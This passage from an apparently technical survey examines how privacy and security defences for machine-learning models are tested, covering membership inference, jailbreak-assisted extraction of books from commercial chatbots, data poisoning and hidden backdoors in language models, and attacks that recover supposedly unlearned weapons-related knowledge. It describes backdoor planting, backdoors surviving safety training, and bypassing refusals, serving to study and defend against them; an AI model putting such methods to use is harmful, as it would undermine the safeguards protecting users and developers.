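DP-SGD most likely did well because it still clips every record's gradient, which limits how much a mislabelled image can change the model, and even a little noise obscures the remaining influence. By contrast, RelaxLoss controls only the average loss of a batch, and much of HAMP's apparent protection came from changing the model's outputs. Aerni and colleagues did not test this explanation. They call for a theory of leakage on natural data, which might yield a smaller proven ε under realistic assumptions.

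The low leakage figures for DP-SGD also come from attacks that failed. The researchers tried three kinds of canary and knew of no adapted attack that beats LiRA when the attacker sees only the final model, but someone may find one. DP-SGD also loses its advantage when it has to be very accurate. At 91.9% accuracy it leaked more than SELENA, which was also more accurate. This may be unavoidable, since theoretical work suggests that a classifier must memorise some rare examples to reach the highest accuracy.

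A developer who needs no formal guarantee should therefore still try DP-SGD first, and a new defence should have to protect privacy better than DP-SGD does at equal accuracy. The filter that Modi and colleagues proposed in 2026 partly combines the two approaches by adding an unproven protection to DP-SGD without changing the proven ε. They note that many earlier defences changed the training procedure in ways that depend heavily on the data, which makes it hard to prove anything about them.

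*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio between a model's loss on new data and its loss on training data, so a developer could notice when a model starts to memorise more without running an attack. But one badly exposed record barely changes a ratio of average losses, just as it barely changes an average true positive rate. Carlini, Chien and colleagues had also found that a related measure, the gap between training and test accuracy, predicted LiRA's average success but not its success at low false positive rates.

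### Why language models are harder to test

The methods described so far require a clear distinction between members and non-members, non-members that resemble the members, and the ability to train a model many times. For large language models, it is unclear whether any of these requirements can be met.

Members and non-members are hard to separate because web text is full of near-copies, a problem that Rando and colleagues also raise. Suppose a hundred websites carry the same news agency story with small changes, and a developer's training data includes 99 of the versions. The last version is a non-member by definition, but the model responds to it much as it would to a member. If an attack labels it a member, that counts as a false positive, even though the attack has correctly detected that the model was trained on the story.

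Matching non-members are scarce because developers train on nearly everything they can collect and often do not disclose what they used. Researchers have therefore assembled test sets after training, taking members from sources the developer probably used and non-members from similar sources. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight of these test sets. They wrote "blind" attacks, which guess membership from the text alone, without querying the model. If members and non-members came from the same source, a blind attack could do no better than chance.

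On all eight, the blind attacks beat the best published result. The table shows five.

| Members | Non-members | Measure | Best published attack | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 | Event pages from 2023 onwards | True positive rate at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Books that GPT-3 had memorised | Books first published in 2023 or later | Area under the curve | 0.880 | 0.914 |
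| Research papers from before March 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | True positive rate at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Research papers from February 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | True positive rate at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| English image captions | Captions translated into English by a program | True positive rate at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |

The methods were crude. For the Wikipedia pages, checking whether a text mentions a date in 2023 or later gave a true positive rate of 52.3%, and a classifier that counts words accounted for the rest of the result. For the third row, the blind attack classified a paper as a member if all its citations dated from before 2022. Narrowing the gap to one month did not fully remove the difference, because topics change quickly. Papers from March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out, were about 25 times as likely as February's to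 contain either "GPT-4" or a phrase tied to a conference deadline that month.

The published attacks may still detect leakage, but these test sets cannot be used to find out, because an attack could get the same score by picking up on dates and vocabulary. Even an attack that beat the blind one might be relying on those cues, since Das and colleagues did not try to make theirs as strong as possible. Likewise, a defence that lowers the score on these test sets may have changed how the model handles recent dates without reducing the leakage. Das and colleagues recommend testing only on models whose developers split the data at random before training, as with the Pile.

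### Strong attacks at a larger scale

The remaining obstacle is that LiRA requires training many models, and most researchers cannot train even one large language model. Most had instead used weaker attacks that need no extra models, and in properly controlled tests these often did barely better than guessing. It was therefore unclear whether language models leak little about their training data or the attacks were poor.

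Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 language models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. For each experiment, they fixed a pool of web texts and trained every model on a random half of it, so that members (the texts used in training) and non-members came from the same source. They used 128 shadow models for each attack after finding that doubling the number to 256 improved the area under the curve by only 0.2%.

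LiRA clearly beat guessing, but not by much. When each model made one pass through an amount of text suited to its size, the area under the curve was 0.592 for 10 million parameters, 0.699 for 85 million, 0.547 for 489 million and 0.553 for about 1 billion. Larger models were not always more exposed. Repetition had a clearer effect. For a model of 44 million parameters, the area was 0.620 after one pass through its data, but 0.744 when the researchers gave it half as much data and two passes. Longer texts and texts that came late in training were easier to detect.

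This is the best evidence so far that the typical text in a large training run is hard to identify, and that the weak attacks did not fail only because they were weak. But the main figures are averages over ordinary web text, with no canaries, so Aerni and colleagues' objection applies. The chance of correctly identifying a given member varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, so a test of one finished model can miss a text that would be exposed if the developer trained the model again. The largest of these models is also very small by current standards.

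### Does a failed membership attack mean the data is safe?

Arguably, a defence that stops every membership attack on a record also stops attackers from extracting the record's text, if they can extract it only from models trained on it. A successful extraction would then show that the record was in the training data, which is the least an attacker can learn about a record.

Failed attacks do not prove that no attacker can tell whether a text was in the training data. Even if that were proven, the model could still reveal the text, because the argument concerns only one copy of it. If a thousand websites carry the same book, a model trained without one of the copies will recite the whole book just as well, so even a perfect attacker could not tell whether that copy was in the training data.

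Extraction experiments suggest that this matters in practice. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They mostly chose books that Cooper and others had found earlier that year to be heavily memorised by Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They measured success by the share of each book that appeared in the output in long, nearly word-for-word passages. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best runs recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. A plain request was enough for Gemini and Grok, while the other two required a jailbreak.

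The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. They did recover nearly all of two of these books, and of two older ones, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used different settings for each model and warn against ranking the models by these figures. The low result for GPT-4.1 is especially hard to interpret because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. A refusal limits what a user sees but does not show how much of the book the model has memorised. Ahmed and colleagues similarly point out that when judges in two US copyright cases noted that the plaintiffs had not demonstrated substantial extraction, this did not mean the models had memorised nothing.

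Nobody has run LiRA on these commercial models, because that would require retraining them many times. So there is no single system on which membership attacks are known to fail while extraction succeeds. Together, the two sets of results show that weak average leakage in models trained once on web text cannot reassure the owner of a famous, much-copied book.

An attacker may also be able to tell that a text was in the training data without realistically being able to extract it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA most confidently classified as members of one model's training data, of which 713 were members. They then estimated how likely the model was to produce the next 50 tokens of each text correctly when given the first 50. For the most extractable of the 713 members, the chance of success on one attempt was about one in 100,000, so an attacker would need about 230,000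 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

A developer therefore has to measure membership inference and extraction separately, and can prepare for both before pretraining begins. In a one-run audit, the invented canaries left out of the training data also serve as matched non-members. Including some canaries once and others many times would show how quickly each risk grows with repetition.

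## Why poisoning and backdoor defences are hard to test

An adversary can plant records in the training data to change how the model behaves. Unlike with canaries, which the developer plants, the developer then doesn't know what to look for in the finished model. Some poisoning just makes a model worse. If an adversary mislabels thousands of training images, for example, accuracy falls and an ordinary test detects the drop. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, contrasts this with a backdoor, which preserves accuracy on ordinary inputs and changes the model's behaviour only when a trigger appears.

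Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, distinguish two ways of planting a backdoor. In data poisoning, the adversary changes only the training data, and the victim trains the model. In model poisoning, the adversary controls the training and supplies a finished model, so the victim has no poisoned data to filter. The backdoor's trigger can be a fixed word, a sentence structure or a topic.

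### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Suppose a backdoor's trigger is three words in a fixed order, from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 125 trillion possible triggers, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years. Thousands of clean results on ordinary prompts don't rule out a backdoor, because ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger.

Benchmark scores don't help detect backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German after a trigger phrase, yet the model scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard tests.

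A tester could find a backdoor's trigger more quickly if similar phrases also had some effect. In the Pythia experiment, similar phrases sometimes activated the backdoor straight after poisoning, but they rarely did so after a little more training on clean data, even though the exact trigger still worked.

### 250 documents at every size

In their main experiment, published in October 2025, Souly and colleagues trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained three models for each combination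 of model size, dataset size and number of poisoned documents, 72 in all.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. (A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing each token from 50 equally likely ones.) They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the average perplexity of the continuations by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably broken.

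With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the adversary did not need more poisoned documents to attack it.

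Fine-tuning gave similar results. When the researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German in response to a trigger, the trigger worked more than 80% of the time once the data included between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. This was true whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few simple behaviours. A more complex one, such as making an AI agent act harmfully in a particular setting, might need more data. They also did not show that a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the training that turns a model into a usable assistant.

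The largest poisoning experiments test a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, partly because researchers can measure this during pretraining. At that stage they can't measure a backdoor that removes refusals, because the model has not yet learned to refuse. The largest experiments therefore cover a behaviour that lets an adversary disrupt a service but not obtain forbidden help from it.

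### Why a percentage is a poor threat model

In the experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise the 13-billion-parameter model. Earlier researchers often assumed that the adversary controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For this model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length in the study, which is about 600 times as many as the experiment needed. A developer who relied on this assumption might reasonably conclude that few adversaries could plant enough documents, and that larger models are safer because the number required grows with the dataset.

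A test that poisons a fixed percentage of the training data can also be too easy. A filter might detect a phrase that appears in 155,000 documents but miss it in 250.

The share of poisoned documents that a filter catches can be misleading, because an attack's success depends on how many get through. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an adversary who edited Wikipedia at the right moments could control about 0.27% of a typical pretraining dataset. In the data for the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be about 418,000 documents. A filter that caught 99.9% of them would still let through about 418, more than enough for the attack to work. If the adversary could plant only 250, a filter that caught 60% would probably be good enough, since it would leave 100, and attacks with 100 documents failed. Evaluators therefore need to test adversaries who plant different numbers of documents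 and report how many remain after filtering.

The success of a poisoning attack can depend on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) poisoned fine-tuning data so that models came to favour a chosen person, country or religion. The attack worked about as well with 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 as with 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000. A test that varied only the number or only the percentage would miss one of these patterns.

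### Certificates from a vote

A certificate against poisoning limits what an adversary can do with a given number of changes to the data, so the developer doesn't have to guess what the adversary will plant. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains one for classifiers by splitting the training data.

1. A fixed formula assigns each record to a part according to the record's content alone, so adding one record does not move any others.
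2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
3. When an input arrives, every model votes for a label, and the system returns the most common one.

Inserting or deleting one record changes one part of the data, and so at most one vote. In the worst case, the adversary takes a vote from the winning label and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The answer therefore cannot change after k insertions or deletions if

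*votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up ≥ 2k + 1*

Covering 250 inserted documents requires a gap of 501 votes, and so at least 501 models even if they all agree. With 500 models, the adversary could force a tie at 250 votes each. Disagreement makes the requirement larger. If 70% of the models vote for the winner and 20% for the runner-up, the system needs 1,002 models. (Altering an existing record counts as two changes, because it amounts to deleting one record and inserting another.)

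Using more models raises the largest possible certificate but leaves less data for each model. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). The last column shows how many insertions or deletions the system could withstand on at least half of the test images while still labelling them correctly.

| Dataset | Number of models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
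|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

On MNIST, the vote makes up for weak individual models because the task is easy. On CIFAR-10, each of the 1,000 models trains on only 50 photographs, and the vote misclassifies more than half of the test images.

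The certificate can cover backdoors as well as other poisoning, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this assumes the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. Each certificate also applies to only one input. The developer cannot use a large gap on ordinary test images to predict the gap on an image that contains the trigger, so the system has to count the votes again for every input.

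For pretraining, the loss of accuracy would be severe. Splitting 260 billion tokens among 501 models gives each about 519 million, enough for a model of about 26 million parameters under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. A vote among models of that size could not replace one model with 13 billion parameters, because none of them would have learned the harder skills. The system would also have to run all 501 models for every answer.

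Free text adds another difficulty because hundreds of models can give the same correct answer in different words, leaving no version with a clear majority. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) has the models vote on one token at a time, all continuing the same text. It certifies two properties. Stability means that the adversary cannot change any token in the answer. Validity means that the adversary cannot produce a particular harmful output, though harmless wording may change.

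A defence based on voting did best on a task with a short list of possible answers, which was to choose the right software tool from 150. The researchers divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples among 500 copies of a model with one billion parameters, and the copies voted on which tool to call. The vote was correct 67% of the time. In the median test case, an adversary would have had to change at least 249 examples to make the system call a different tool. Running the models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 for a single model, although running them in parallel would remove most of the delay.

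The certificates for open-ended answers were much weaker. With 20 models, basic voting guaranteed that the first 6.1 tokens on average would stay the same if one example was changed, but only the first half a token if nine were. Validity certificates covered more tokens, 20.8 and 9.2 for the same model, because they rule out only one harmful continuation.

These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies began from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor already in that model could change every vote.

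However, the certificates assume the worst case, in which a single poisoned example can control a model completely, whereas even 100 poisoned documents were too few in the pretraining study. Voting may therefore protect against more poisoning than the certificates guarantee. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the data, far beyond the certified limit, and compared a single model with a vote among 20. In the case where the attack worked best, its success rate was 48.9% against the single model and 5.7% against the vote. But the attack came from an earlier benchmark, and an adversary who knew about the vote might do better.

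### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a company that hires someone else to train a model cannot catch every backdoor by inspecting the result. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the classifier approves it.

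The first construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" can hide a backdoor in any classifier from a tester who can only send inputs and read the outputs. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The backdoored model changes its answer when an input contains a valid signature. Finding even one input on which the backdoored and honest models differ would amount to forging a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography relies on the same assumption.

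A tester who can read the parameters might notice the part of the network that checks signatures, but that would not reveal an input that triggers the backdoor. The second construction hides the backdoor even from this tester. It applies to random Fourier features, an older kind of network in which training adjusts only the last layer and the first layer keeps its random numbers. The malicious firm draws those numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Unless certain problems about lattices (grids of points) are easier than cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one, even given all its parameters and training data.

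In the second construction, the firm can run exactly the training program the bank asked for, on the data the bank supplied, and tamper only with the source of random numbers. A proof that the firm ran the right program would therefore not rule out a backdoor. The construction's weakness, which the signature version lacks, is that anyone who sees one altered input can make the same alteration to others.

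The paper proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient detector can catch every backdoor in a classifier. Its conclusion that detection is impossible goes further than this proof, because a detector may still catch many of the backdoors that real adversaries plant. The proofs also assume an adversary who controls the training, and the paper says that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably leave detectable traces.

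The result for a tester who sees the parameters does not cover language models, because developers train every layer of a language model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to networks from any training method, including language models, but only if the developer then obfuscates the network, rewriting it to hide how it works. The proof also relies on a stronger cryptographic assumption. Nobody has proved a comparable result for a language model whose developer releases the parameters without obfuscating them.

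A customer who does not trust a supplier cannot rely on a clean inspection of its model. It is sometimes easier to neutralise a possible backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that this can work when the correct answers have a suitable structure. For example, suppose the correct output is a weighted sum of the input numbers. The user adds random numbers to the input, runs the model on the result and on the random numbers alone, and subtracts the second output from the first. Neither query contains the trigger, but the difference is still the right answer. The answers to most questions people ask a chatbot have no such structure.

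### Testing detectors on planted backdoors

Researchers test a detector by planting backdoors themselves and counting how many it finds. Recent tests cover many kinds of trigger. *BackFlush* (2026) used typos, repeated words, phrases and patterns, and *ConfGuard* (2025) included triggers based on sentence structure and writing style. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) compares backdoors planted by fine-tuning with others written directly into a model's parameters. It argues that different backdoors share internal features that one detector can use.

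The tests use a realistic variety of triggers, but often an unrealistic amount of poisoned data. *ConfGuard* poisoned 10% of the training data in its main experiment. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment, fewer than 100 poisoned examples in 100,000 (under 0.1%) were enough. A model trained on thousands of poisoned examples may show clearer signs of a backdoor than one that has barely learned it, so a detector's score at 10% is weak evidence of how it would perform at 0.1%.

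Whether a defence works also depends on the behaviour the attacker planted. *ConfGuard* looks for stretches of output with unusually high model confidence, which suits a backdoor that makes the model repeat a fixed text. It would probably miss the gibberish backdoor in the pretraining study, because a model generates random text with low confidence.

*ConfGuard*'s designers tested the detector on equal numbers of inputs with and without triggers. Triggers are rare in ordinary use, so most alarms would be false, as in membership inference when few records are members. If one input in a million contains a trigger, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of the others raises about 10,000 false alarms for each input that contains one.

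*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested detectors on three backdoors of increasing difficulty. The first had a simple trigger that the model had learned well, and every method had an area under the curve above 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. Methods that examine the model's internal activity did worse on the second, whose trigger depended on context. The third was in a model trained to hide it from those methods. The paper's own detector, which does not rely on patterns of internal activity, still found this backdoor every time.

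That is encouraging, but the hidden backdoor was an adaptive attack on the older detectors, not on the new one. An adversary who knew about the new detector could train against it too, and testing it against such an attack would better show how long its advantage will last.

Draganov and colleagues tested defences that inspect or alter the training data, and gave the defenders far more knowledge than they would normally have. They told one filter, a language model, exactly how the attack worked and what it promoted. Another defence had a language model rewrite every answer in the dataset. None of the 11 defences reliably stopped the attack, although some of the filters did stop standard poisoning attacks. A developer who tested those filters only on the standard attacks would have had good results and overestimated how much protection they gave.

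Questioning the finished model sometimes revealed a problem, but this worked less well when the hidden preference appeared only after a password. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining such audits with records of where the data came from. In most of their experiments, they poisoned every example in the dataset, so the results apply better to a malicious supplier of fine-tuning data than to someone who slips a few pages onto the web. In tests of the attack on three further models with two targets, the models named the target as their favourite between 6% and 96% of the time.

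### Does later training remove a backdoor?

A pretrained model goes through several more stages before release, and any of them might erase a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, a backdoor that made the model switch to German slowly became less reliable. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the earlier data, but they had too few examples to explain why.

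Fine-tuning worked faster. As a stand-in for safety training, the researchers trained the backdoored models to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples reduced the attack's success rate to below 30% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and more fine-tuning reduced it almost to zero on Pythia. However, these examples directly opposed the hidden behaviour. Ordinary safety training also opposes a backdoor that removes refusals, but it might include nothing that opposes a backdoor that inserts flaws into code.

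Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how long backdoors last. Souly and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2024), who found that a backdoor planted in pretraining to make the model output gibberish survived later training, while one that removed refusals mostly did not. They also cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who found that backdoors in a model from Anthropic's Claude family survived standard safety training, and that larger models kept them more often. Those backdoors were planted through fine-tuning, so the result may not apply to poisoned web text.

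A malicious trainer can make a backdoor much harder to remove than someone who only poisons data can. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors proves that a trainer can rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same answers but does not change under further training by gradient descent. A customer would notice if fine-tuning changed nothing, but the trainer might protect only the part of the model that contains the backdoor.

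In all the experiments on later training, the researchers knew the trigger and could check whether it still worked. A developer who suspects a backdoor but does not know its trigger cannot run this check, so they cannot tell whether later training has removed the backdoor.

Comparing the suspect model with a clean one might reveal a backdoor. *BackFlush*, for example, adds new backdoors to a model and checks how easily the model learns them, because a model that already has a backdoor starts with a lower loss than a clean one. The paper demonstrates this on a one-billion-parameter model. For a large commercial model, a clean counterpart would require a second full pretraining run, on data verified to be free of poison. Full runs are so expensive that even Souly and colleagues, who trained 72 models for their main experiment, used existing Pythia checkpoints for their follow-up work.

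Measuring how often a detector raises false alarms requires many clean models. To show with 95% confidence that it wrongly flags fewer than 5% of clean models, an evaluator would need to test about 60 of them without a false alarm. Researchers can produce that many by fine-tuning copies of one small public model that they assume to be clean. But the copies share the same pretraining, so the test cannot show how the detector would behave on separately pretrained models, or whether it would find a backdoor that was already in the public model.

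## Testing whether knowledge was removed or locked in a model

A developer who discovers poisoned records after training, or who receives a request to delete someone's data, wants a model that has learned nothing from those records. Deleting them from the dataset does not change a model already trained on them, so the developer needs unlearning, which changes the model itself. Researchers have also proposed unlearning as a way to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a virus more infectious, so that no jailbreak can bring it out.

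### Deleting records exactly

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, describe the gold standard as a model that nobody can distinguish from one retrained without the deleted data. Training is random, so the standard compares distributions. Unlearning is exact if, for every set E of possible models,

*Pr[the unlearned model is in E] = Pr[a model retrained without the data is in E]*

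Retraining from scratch meets this standard but requires a full training run. Sharding takes less compute. The developer divides the data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote, as in the certificates against poisoning. To delete a record, the developer removes it from its shard and retrains only that shard's model. Because the other models were not trained on the record, the whole system then has the same distribution as if the record had never been used. This holds only if the record did not affect which shards the other records went to.

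With 20 shards, deleting one record takes about a twentieth of the computation of a full retraining. This advantage shrinks as deletion requests accumulate, since 20 records chosen at random would fall in about 13 different shards on average. Each model also learns from less data, which makes sharding as unattractive for large language models as voting was.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model to be close to one retrained without the deleted records. For some simple kinds of model, a proof bounds the remaining difference using two parameters, ε and δ, as in differential privacy. Language models usually have no such proof, so the evaluator has to look for traces of those records, for instance by membership inference.

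Verifying exact unlearning requires checking the procedure, because the distribution a model came from cannot be determined from a single finished model. Even exact deletion does not remove the knowledge if other copies of the text remain in the data.

### Why a topic is harder to remove

Nobody has a comparable definition for removing a topic. A developer who wants a model to know nothing about biological weapons cannot say exactly which records to leave out, because relevant facts also appear in virology textbooks, medical papers and news reports.

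For single facts, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, propose a definition. (The weights are the model's parameters.) Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been different, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different:

*mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer = 0*

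Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If a model's weights have zero mutual information with the correct choice between two years, someone who studied the weights could do no better than a coin flip at choosing between them. This definition of removal applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess from other knowledge. It does not work for a skill such as programming, which does not break down into independent facts.

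### Three claims and their tests

A developer who reports that a model has "unlearned" something could mean any of three things.

| Claim | Test | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not say it | Ordinary questions | Whether a jailbreak would bring it out |
| The model cannot readily be made to say it | Attacks with a stated budget, through the input, the internal activity or the weights | Whether a better attack or a larger budget would work |
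| The information is gone from the weights | Retraining on some of the removed facts, then testing on others | Whether the model hides each fact in a different way |

If an attack that supplies no new knowledge recovers a fact, the fact was still in the weights. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the fact was removed. Membership inference does not settle whether a fact is still in the weights. As Deeb and Roger point out, it tests whether a particular record was in the training data, and the model may have learned the same fact elsewhere.

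Deeb and Roger accept that making information hard enough to reach could suffice for safety, so some developers may not need to show that it was removed. But they note that evaluators tend to overestimate how well models resist jailbreaks, so removal gives better assurance.

### Recovering facts without teaching them

A test that retrains the model must not teach it the answers, so Deeb and Roger divided each set of facts into five groups of 157 and unlearned all five. They then retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. If learning about some events brought back the dates of unrelated ones, the model must have kept those dates.

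The researchers tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Meta's Llama 3 8B. One raises the model's loss on the unwanted facts, another (RMU) disrupts its internal activity when the topic comes up, and the third trains it on wrong answers. The facts came from lists of historical dates, exam questions, and WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. The researchers considered only versions that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on other material. For all three sources, retraining brought accuracy on these facts back to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining.

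That percentage is easy to misread, because guessing among four answers already scores 25%. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 62%, but even complete removal would give a recovery rate of about 36%.

The researchers also used invented birthdays as a control. A model that had never seen them scored at most 31.2% after training on the other groups, so the retraining taught it almost nothing about the birthdays in the test. When they taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods. This suggests that facts added by fine-tuning are easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Researchers who test unlearning on invented facts may therefore overestimate how well it works on real ones, although this comparison rests on a single dataset.

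In a harder test, Deeb and Roger hid some people's birthdays in a model but not others'. This lowered accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. They still expect their method to miss facts that are hidden separately, for example in different layers.

### Is unlearning different from refusal?

Łucki and colleagues compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with DPO, a standard way to train a model to refuse. They applied each to a model with seven billion parameters and measured accuracy on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. The original model scored 64.4%.

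| Attempt to recover the knowledge | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 examples that exclude the dangerous topics | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Removing certain patterns from the internal activity | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Removing under 3% of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Adding optimised text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

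Deleting weights or patterns of activity cannot teach a model biology, so any knowledge these interventions recovered was already there. For RMU, they recovered everything the original model knew, so unlearning had hidden the knowledge much as refusal training does. NPO resisted the interventions somewhat better, but it also reduced accuracy on a general test from 58.1% to 52.1%.

The optimised text in the last row came from a version of the gradient attack GCG that Łucki and colleagues adapted to the way RMU works. Earlier researchers had reported that GCG failed against RMU, but the adapted version recovered most of the lost accuracy.

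Recovered accuracy is stronger evidence that the knowledge is still in the weights than that an attacker could use it. With the added text, the model sometimes chose correct multiple-choice answers again but still wrote gibberish. In other cases it conversed normally but often gave wrong and overconfident answers to WMDP questions.

### Attacking the weights as well as the input

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods with 11 attacks. Five attacks changed only the model's input, and six changed its weights or internal activity. For four of the methods, the table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions and a score for the quality of longer answers on ordinary subjects.

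| Method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Answer quality (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Representation rerouting would have looked almost perfect to an evaluator who tested only with inputs. Yet the study's fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. TAR resisted these attacks, but the model had largely lost the ability to write fluently.

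These results also matter for closed models, whose users can change only the input. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models tested, and at least as well as secret input attacks supplied by the UK AI Security Institute on 60. Fine-tuning may therefore give developers a cautious estimate of what an unknown jailbreak could extract. However, all 65 models derive from one Llama model, and most are successive stages of the same eight training runs, so they are not independent evidence.

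### What an average score can hide

All these tests report averages, which can hide a small body of knowledge that survives intact. In the study by Łucki and colleagues, RMU scored 29.9%, which is close to chance. A model that knew 83 of the 1,273 answers and guessed the rest would score about the same, and those 83 could all concern one dangerous technique. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) observe in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that WMDP accuracy is sometimes unrelated to whether a model has unlearned particular categories of weapons knowledge.

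Requests to delete personal data raise the same problem as the "name and shame" defence. A method that works for 990 of 1,000 people has a good average result even if it fails completely for the other ten.

The developer promised each person that their data would be deleted, so the evaluator should judge the method by its worst cases. One way to do this is to plant made-up records (canaries) in the training data, delete them by the same method as real records, and report the results for the most exposed canaries separately.

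### Models that are meant to resist retraining

When a developer publishes a model's weights, an attacker can run the model without any output filter or monitoring, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The safeguards have to be in the weights, which the attacker can change, so an evaluator has to search over changes to the weights as well as over inputs. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that leading developers of open-weight models thoroughly test what their models can do once someone removes the safeguards.

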